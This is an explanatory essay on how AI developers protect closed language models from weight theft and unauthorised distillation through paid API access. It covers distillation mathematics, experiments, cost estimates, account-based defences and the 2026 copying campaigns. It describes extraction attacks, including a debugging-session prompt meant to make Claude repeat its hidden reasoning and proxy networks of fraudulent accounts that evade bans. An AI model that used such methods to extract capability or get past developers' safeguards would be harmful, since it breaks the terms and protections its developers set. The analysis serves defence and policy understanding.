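# The sell-and-keep problem: protecting an AI model's capability while selling access to it

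## What an AI developer sells and what it wants to keep

A company that develops a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually earns money from it by selling access. Customers send text to the model, which runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and get text back. They don't receive the model itself, but a rival who buys enough of its answers can use them to train a model of its own. The developer therefore has the awkward job of protecting an ability it paid a great deal to create while sending samples of that ability to every paying customer.

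### The model, the file and the interface

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the model produces text well. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the model's parts connect can run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights. It estimated that the weights file for a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) is terabytes in size. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a model costs little by comparison. Models read and write in tokens, words or pieces of words (three words make about four tokens on average), and developers usually charge by the token. RAND estimated that a thief with the weights could generate text for less than half a cent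 per thousand tokens.

A model's weights are a file, while its capability is what it can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. Two models with quite different weights can do the same task equally well, so a rival can acquire a capability without seeing the file.

Customers' programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a request and returns the answer. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and offers only API access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The sell-and-keep problem therefore applies to closed models.

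Many recent models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that they do this because a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

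### Three routes of loss

Stealing the weights is the most direct way to take a model's capability. An intruder who copies the file can run the model without paying for it or being watched by the developer. RAND listed 38 methods of attack, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and since most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file, the developer can put the weights behind an interface that lets programs run them but resists copying.

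A rival could also take the training methods, by spying or by hiring someone who knows them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds these methods much harder to contain, because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most important are also very short. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The main defence is therefore to divide up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen method is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief who has them can apply the method to model after model.

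The remaining route is to buy the answers. The copier opens an account, or borrows someone else's, sends prompts, and trains a student on the responses. This produces a different model with some of the teacher's capability, but doesn't give the copier the teacher's weights or its developer's methods. How much capability the student gains is an empirical question. RAND's 2024 study included distillation among its 38 methods of attack, but most of the experts consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and the study did not cover the misuse of legitimate APIs.

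Encryption and access control are the standard tools for keeping secrets. Encryption makes a copied disk unreadable, and access control determines which people and programs may use what is on it. Both can protect weights, and they can protect methods at least as far as these are written down. Because customers need neither the weights nor the methods, a developer can lock both away completely and still have a product to sell.

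It cannot do that with the answer. Encryption protects the answer only on its way to the customer, who must be able to read it. Access control keeps out people without accounts, but a copier can pay for one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a copying campaign that the company found in the summer of 2026. It states that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model and did not break OpenAI's encryption or compromise a database. The campaign sought hidden reasoning, which OpenAI never meant to release, so it is not a pure case of buying what is on sale, but the material still came out through the channel that customers ordinarily use.

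### The tension

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the problem before large language models existed. It examined online services that charged customers for each prediction from a model, and pointed to a tension between letting people openly query a model and keeping the model secret.

The simplest example from Tramèr and colleagues is logistic regression, a basic statistical model that takes *d* input numbers *x* and returns a probability *p*, where ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*. The secrets are the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *β*. Each query gives the customer one *x* and one *p*, and so one linear equation in those *d* + 1 unknowns. After *d* + 1 random queries the customer can, with high probability, solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on Amazon's service against models they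 had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. In one case they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on the BigML service took 4,013 queries, which would cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's minimum charge, depending on the subscription.

A language model has far more weights and usually returns only text, so a copier tries to reproduce its capability rather than solve for its weights. The problem still has the same structure, because the developer earns revenue from every token it serves and a copier can use those tokens as training data.

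Tramèr and colleagues observe that a provider may spend heavily on training at the start and recover the money through later charges, and that this plan fails if a customer can copy the model for less than those charges. Suppose a developer makes a profit of half a cent on every thousand tokens. To earn back $78 million, it must sell about 15.6 trillion tokens. A copier has to buy only as many as it needs to train its student model, and a rival developer will compare that bill with the cost of creating the capability itself, which is much larger than the price of ordinary use.

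The developer may be able to ease this tension in three ways. It could refuse to serve copiers, if it could tell them from other customers. It could withhold tokens that customers do not need, as providers do with reasoning traces. Perhaps it could also alter its answers in a way that harms a model trained on them more than a person reading them. None of these removes the problem, because a copier can still learn from whatever an honest customer can use, but they may substantially change the price and quality of the copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on what the company calls early evidence, that new methods cut the data that copiers harvest from its models by around 90 to 99%.

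Copyright lets a publisher sell readable text without giving up control of it, but it does not protect an AI developer in the same way. Someone who collects a model's answers to copy it wants the ability to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, not just the answers themselves. That copier resembles a reader who learns from a book, and copyright does not forbid learning. At least in the United States, the collected answers also generally have no copyright to infringe. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a student post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that a federal appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and that the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026.

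A chef's dish is a closer comparison. The chef keeps the recipe but has to serve the dish, and a good cook who eats it may work out roughly how to make it. But a diner eats one dinner and needs years of skill to learn much from it, while a copier can collect hundreds of thousands of a model's outputs and train a student model on them automatically. The copier also doesn't recover the recipe, because the student imitates the teacher's results without revealing how the teacher's developer got them.

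At least one court has treated the scale of data collection as important. In *Compulife v. Newman*, which Tiwari discusses, the defendants had someone scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The court found the mass scraping improper, even though anyone could look up any single quote. Tiwari doubts that the ruling carries over neatly to paying API customers, because they have express permission to send queries, which the scrapers lacked.

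### A short history

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, in which a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to all the possible answers. These probabilities carry information about how the answers resemble one another, which a correct label alone does not. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could copy models through a paid interface. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas for language models. The Stanford group paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 worked examples and spent less than $100 training a small Meta model on them. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89, on a limited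 set of single-turn requests such as drafting emails. Alpaca also got the capital of Tanzania wrong, and its basic command of language came from Meta's training. The public dispute began in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models at a low reported cost. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence too, but Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had offered no proof. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and OpenAI investigate whether DeepSeek illicitly obtained data from ChatGPT* reported that DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Larger accusations followed in 2026, including Anthropic's claim that three Chinese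 laboratories had collected over 16 million exchanges with its models. One of the three, Moonshot AI, has denied developing its models through distillation.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Developers use distillation every day and did not want to condemn it, so they needed to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, makes this distinction. It treats distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or when a permissive licence on an open model allows it. Adversarial distillation, in the Forum's account, often involves malicious actors who gain covert or indirect access to a teacher model, see only its outputs, and train a student model on them to replicate the teacher's capabilities. This often breaks the developer's terms of use.

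Authorised distillation is routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accused the three laboratories, says that frontier developers regularly distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Forum's brief links to Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 4, two model families whose developers used larger models to help train smaller ones. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. An owner has better training material than a copier, because it can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities and activations as well as its text.

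The Forum's definition uses "often" twice where a strict definition would state a condition, and it describes the people involved as malicious, although, according to the brief, each method it lists also has benign uses. The plainer term "unauthorised distillation" means distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher model's developer, whether or not anyone hid it or meant harm. Developers' terms tend to be narrower than a general ban on training. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes OpenAI's services agreement as generally forbidding customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions.

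Alpaca shows how much depends on the buyer's purpose. Taori and colleagues published their data and methods and prohibited commercial use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms ruled out competing models. A company that bought the same 52,000 answers to build a rival product would have broken those terms, even though OpenAI's servers would have sent it the same text.

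## How capability passes from answers into another model

To distil a model, a copier chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a student on the rest. The teacher's developer sees only the requests, but every step affects how much capability the student gains.

### Assembling the training set

A copier can take prompts from an existing pool of questions or generate new ones from a few examples. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares copying methods of both kinds. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues made a set of trivia questions by taking ten examples from a public test, showing ChatGPT five at a time and asking for more like them until they had 6,000. For a broader set, they gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had already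 put online, about 50,000 of them from the website ShareGPT, without sending any requests themselves. A copier can therefore get a developer's answers through customers who mean no harm.

Good prompts can be harder to get than good answers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a serious training set has around a million prompts, and that these are often the hardest part to obtain. Libon and colleagues therefore give a copier both a query budget, which is the number of requests it can make, and a data budget, which is the number of different prompts it has. A copier with more requests than prompts can send a prompt again when the first answer is poor.

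The next step is to filter the teacher's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a typical procedure. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which it added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The combined 804,745 samples averaged 5,355 tokens, and three quarters were maths or code, where a program can often check the answer. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was authorised distillation, but a copier could filter the same way.

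The copier then needs a student, normally an existing model and often an open-weight one that already has a good command of language. The copier fine-tunes this model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. For each prompt, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time.

### Text and probabilities

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *q* the student's probabilities. The loss for training on sampled text is

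Loss(text) = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

or minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's tokens. It falls as the student finds the teacher's answer less surprising.

If the copier can also see the teacher's probabilities *p*, it can train the student to match all of them:

Loss(probabilities) = Σₜ Σₐ *p*(*a* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) log [*p*(*a* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) / *q*(*a* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)]

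Here *a* runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) writes this loss as −Σ *p* log *q*. The two versions are equivalent for training because the difference between them depends only on the teacher.

Suppose that after the words "The film was", the teacher gives 60% to "good", 30% to "great" and 10% to "long". The copier receives an answer containing only one of these, say "great". Training on that text makes "great" more likely at the expense of every other token, including "good", to which the teacher gave a higher probability. The student would learn all three proportions at once if it were trained on the probabilities instead. Averaged over many unfiltered samples, both kinds of training push the student in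 the same direction, but each sample gives a very noisy signal. To estimate the 30% to within about three percentage points (one standard error), the copier would need around 230 samples from the same point in the same text.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, points out that closed models' APIs do not expose what the technical form of distillation requires, although some have returned log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. Customers copying a closed model therefore generally have to train on its text.

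A copier who sees only text can do more than train a student to imitate the teacher's answers. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues test pair the teacher's answer with the student's own attempt at the same prompt and train the student to prefer the teacher's. This targets the student's current mistakes without requiring the teacher's output probabilities.

### Why the working teaches more than the answer

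One of the maths problems in DeepSeek's training data is to find the only whole number *n* that makes a certain expression a whole number. The answer is 12. A student that trains on just the question and "12" has to predict the answer without any intermediate steps, and may learn little except to say "12" to that question. The full sample simplifies the expression to √(*n*⁴ + 289), rewrites 289 as 17², factors a difference of squares, tries the possible factors and checks the result. Each step is a small prediction that the student can nearly make already, and factoring a difference of squares is useful in many other problems.

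*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how removing the working from a teacher model's answers affects a student trained on them. The teacher, with 14 billion weights, answered 10,000 prompts on maths, code and general requests. A student with 7 billion weights trained on the full answers solved 67.8% of 500 competition maths problems, while a fresh student trained on the answers without the working solved 31.4%. The second student's coding was no worse, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. Part of the fall in maths may have occurred because the student learned to answer without showing its working, not because it knew less. The experiment also used explanations written in the ordinary answer, with the teacher's separate reasoning mode switched off, so it is only indirect evidence about long hidden traces.

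The same argument applies to agents, which are models that carry out a task by using tools over many steps. When an agent repairs a program, the transcript shows which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it did after the first test failed. These steps are much of the skill, and the finished repair does not show them. Transcripts are also harder to collect, because the copier has to supply a task and a working environment for the agent to act in. In February 2026, Interconnects judged Claude much more valuable as a teacher of agentic behaviour than earlier versions had been, because no other model quite matched it. It expected that advantage to shrink within months.

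### The teacher as grader

A copier can also use a teacher to mark the student's work. In reinforcement learning the student makes several attempts at each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method gives each attempt the value

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score, so that it counts only in comparison with the other attempts at the same prompt. A program can score a maths answer. For an essay or a plan the copier needs some other judge, and a strong model can do the job by following a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain.

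Using a closed model to grade another model's training attempts is difficult because there are so many attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and graded them with simple rules. natolambert argues that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use the strongest closed models as graders on that scale, and that the gain would not be large because model graders are messy.

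A copier could spend less by paying a closed model to compare pairs of responses, then training its own grader on the results so that it no longer has to pay for judgments. DeepSeek trained a grader this way for general requests, using its own earlier model, V3, as the judge. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek dropped pairs without a clear winner and trained a separate reward model on the remaining 66,000, which then graded R1's attempts. Hiding a closed model's reasoning traces would not prevent this kind of copying, since the grader can be trained on verdicts without explanations.

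In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman list ranked responses and the cleaning and scoring of existing data among the things copiers collect. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had given Claude rubric-based grading tasks. According to Interconnects, it is extremely unlikely that these tasks fed a live training run, because the requests were spread across so many accounts, and the volume was too small to have mattered much.

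### What the experiments found

Early evidence was discouraging for copiers. Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests with right answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before the training, and ChatGPT scored 31. LLaMA's score fell to 15 after training on a broad collection of conversations, but rose to 27 when it was trained instead on 6,000 targeted trivia questions.

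The students had mostly picked up style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student 81%. Crowd workers without much time or expertise could easily mistake confident, tidy answers for correct ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use that knowledge. They thought a company whose lead came from a strong base model was fairly safe, while one relying on fine-tuning data was more exposed.

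By 2025 open base models had improved, and some teacher models showed long reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on its 800,000 samples from R1 and published the results below. AIME is an American school mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
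|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

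The most useful comparison is between the two Qwen 32B rows. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other only on R1's answers. The distilled copy scored higher than the first on every test, but lower than R1. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model's worked answers was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

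Capability can transfer unevenly. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, easily beat GPT-4o at competition maths but clearly lost to it on science and programming. DeepSeek built it from a version of Qwen specialised in maths, which probably explains part of the unevenness. The result also fits the earlier finding that students improve most in the areas with the most training data.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *s1* how few reasoning traces would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had them all answered by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted samples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drew 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its score on AIME 2024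 rose from 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). It reached 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. Gemini scored 60.0%.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the result suggests that a student model can learn to work through a problem from a failed attempt. The choice of samples mattered much more. Samples chosen at random, or only by length or diversity, led to scores around 30% lower on average, while training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000.

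These results conflict with the 2023 study less than they seem to. A thousand traces can't contain much new mathematics, so the base model must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed, and the traces trained it to apply that knowledge in longer reasoning. DeepSeek's student model, trained on 800 times as many samples, scored 72.6 on the same contest. The comparison is loose because the teachers and starting models differed, but the first thousand traces seem to have added about as many points as the next 800,000.

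Both teacher models output their full reasoning, which most closed models no longer do, and neither study tested agents. There is less evidence that agentic skill transfers as easily. Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI and MiniMax had concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. If that is right, the two companies thought these skills were worth collecting, but it doesn't show what their models gained.

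A model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the preference too, but generally only if it had started from the same base model as the teacher. Developers that distil their own models therefore have reason to worry about this kind of transfer, while a copier that starts from a different base model should gain little or nothing from it.

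### What limits the student

Size sets one limit. Busbridge and colleagues start from a formula for the loss of a language model after ordinary training:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More data shrinks *B*/*D*^β but does not change *A*/*N*^α, so more text cannot lower a small model's loss below a certain level. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted a similar law for distillation that also depends on the teacher's loss. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

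"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that distillation doesn't produce a better student than ordinary training if both have enough data and computing power. Distillation gets a student to a given level sooner if the student's training budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. A copier automatically meets the second condition because someone else has already paid for the teacher.

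They also confirmed a capacity gap: beyond some point, a better teacher makes a worse student, because the student can no longer follow the teacher's predictions. These students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a copier that fine-tunes an existing model on text. But developers report something similar in practice. natolambert says that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty switching to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model. A copier may therefore not get the best training data by buying answers from the most expensive model.

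The choice of base model matters as much as its size. In DeepSeek's table, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B have similar scores, though Llama has more than twice as many weights. Gudibande and colleagues gained far more by using a larger base model than by adding imitation data. This favours copiers that can already train a strong model or can download one. It also means that as open-weight models improve, every closed model's answers become more useful to a copier.

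Reinforcement learning needs attempts by the student model itself, so a copier can't replace them with answers bought from another model. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes the largest share of reinforcement learning's compute. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled students, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. According to natolambert, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is now only the start of a long process, and distillation contributes less to the finished model than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

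*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes a similar case. It calls frontier outputs a fantastic and fairly sample-efficient way to get reasoning started, but argues that they aren't the main driver of progress at Chinese laboratories and that losing them probably wouldn't slow those laboratories much. Wildeford and Bearman regard distillation as a serious threat to American companies, but they also accept that it is unclear how much capability it transfers and that training on another model's outputs doesn't always improve a model.

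The experiments support parts of both views. A student can gain a great deal quickly in an area where it is weak and its teacher is strong. Interconnects acknowledges that a laboratory without its own training pipeline for some skill can get a massive boost this way. None of the experiments shows a student matching a frontier teacher in every area. Much of the gain may come early, however, which is a problem for the developer. If a thousand well-chosen traces are enough to start a skill, a defence that only catches enormous campaigns will miss some of the most valuable copying.

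### What the answers cost

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges. Assuming 2,000 tokens per answer, the answers total 32 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million output tokens, they would cost a copier $640,000, excluding input. For comparison, Interconnects puts the fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, at 20 billion tokens.

Answer length affects the cost more than anything else. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies the same price to that range and to the amounts of data in the 2025 experiments.

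| Answers collected | Tokens each | Total tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,029 (the pool behind the 1,000 traces) | 5,000 (assumed) | 0.3 billion | $5,900 |
| 804,745 (DeepSeek's training set) | 5,355 | 4.3 billion | $86,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 (assumed) | 32 billion | $640,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 (assumed) | 160 billion | $3.2 million |
| 16 million | 25,000 (assumed) | 400 billion | $8 million |

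These figures leave out the answers that a copier pays for and then discards. If DeepSeek's set had needed four answers for every one kept, it would have cost about $345,000. Input could also add a lot to the cost for agents, which may reread a growing transcript at every step.

The $640,000 for 16 million short answers is less than 1% of the reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and even $8 million is only about 10%. R1 is a fairer comparison because a copier, unlike GPT-4's developer, starts from a base model that someone has already paid for. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. That covers R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 itself, but not the base model or the trial runs on a smaller one. On these numbers, the short answers cost more than twice as much as turning V3-Base into R1, a strong reasoning model.

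So a copier saves on the research that comes before a training run, the experiments needed to find out what works, but not necessarily on the run itself. Wildeford and Bearman cite data from the research group Epoch AI which suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Even the $8 million bill is less than 0.05% of that. This comparison overstates the copier's saving, since the $18 billion also paid for many models and for methods that the answers don't reveal.

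A company that is short of chips may care more about computing power than price. The teacher's developer runs the hardware that generates the answers, so Interconnects treats API access as a way to get more computing power without owning more hardware. Making synthetic data for Olmo 3 took millions of chip-hours. Lambert thinks it is far easier for a Chinese laboratory to gain access to an API that bars it than to smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips.

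## Why protection starts with accounts and billing

A copier needs an account, or the use of someone else's, to get a closed model's answers, so developers have built many of their defences around accounts. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists Anthropic's basic checks: a phone number, a credit card, a matching billing address and a location in a country where the company sells. Developers also set rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time. These checks cover who is buying and how much, but not what the answers could teach another model.

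### Why developers check accounts

A developer can refuse to open an account, slow it down or close it, but it can't take back an answer it has already sent. It also has few legal rights over that answer. OpenAI's terms assign ownership of outputs to the user, as VentureBeat points out, so OpenAI's clearest complaint against a copier is that the account holder broke a contract. Closing the account enforces that contract without going to court, but this only works while a new account is hard to get.

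Developers probably also had the necessary systems already. A company that sells computing online has to catch stolen credit cards, and one that gives new customers free credit has to stop people from opening hundreds of accounts to collect it. Providers also use rate limits to share scarce chips among customers. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described distillation to the US Senate as one of several kinds of misuse that providers already work to detect, including scams and cyberattacks (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anthropic's Clio system compared patterns across conversations, and Qian recounts that it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which the company then banned. Using such tools against copiers would have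 been a natural step, but this is an inference, because developers have published little about how their defences came about.

Another reason is that the harm comes from many answers together rather than any single one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A filter that judges each request separately would find nothing wrong, so the developer has to examine requests together, and grouping them by account is the obvious way to start.

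This explanation fits ordinary answers well but hidden reasoning poorly. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that tells Claude it is in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. A developer can recognise that request as improper the first time it arrives.

Customers also pay for answers at full quality. If a developer makes its answers less useful for training, it risks making them worse for everyone. A ban affects only one account, but a customer whom the developer bans by mistake gets no answers at all. Toner told the Senate that many possible measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. Developers have still tried to alter their answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was working on ways to make outputs less useful for copying "without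 degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentioned defences that can lower the performance of a student model.

Money is the least convincing explanation, at least for Anthropic. Copiers who pay are customers, so a developer could be slow to look for them. But at list prices, and on the earlier assumptions about answer length, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would have brought in between $640,000 and $8 million. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to Chinese-controlled firms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Anthropic expected this to affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) traces that estimate to an executive who spoke to the Financial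 Times. A company prepared to lose that much had little reason to ignore copying for at most $8 million in sales. The incentive might be stronger for a cloud company that resells another developer's model, because it earns money from the traffic and the copied capability isn't its own.

### The disclosures of February 2026

Within two weeks of each other, three American developers described campaigns to copy their models. Anthropic published the most detailed description on 23 February, accusing three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on sales in China.

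| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, acceptable rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
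| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timings that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax made up about four fifths of the total, although DeepSeek got most of the public attention. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based partly on IP addresses and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Billing records therefore helped Anthropic connect accounts that had passed its billing checks.

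Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Any defence that depends on who holds an account has this weakness, because a copier that passes the checks can use each new model from the day of release. The newest model usually gives the most valuable answers.

The laboratories got access to Claude through commercial proxy services, which hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. It spread this combined traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that sell Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

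OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on 12 February. According to The News, OpenAI said in it that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that OpenAI complained of networks of unauthorised resellers and said copiers had moved beyond extracting reasoning to longer processes that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* took the memo as a sign that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not solved the problem.

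Google's report, published on the same day, instead describes frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world, using legitimate API access. In the case it sets out, someone sent over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's own language. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability into languages other than English. Google claims that its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. If copiers are this widespread, a rule against customers in one country will miss many of them.

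Outsiders can't check most of these claims because Anthropic's post describes the kinds of evidence it used but doesn't include the underlying records. The company also used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that some critics saw the accusations as an attempt to keep a competitive advantage through tighter regulation. Others called the accusations hypocritical, and Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had used for training. That complaint about consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

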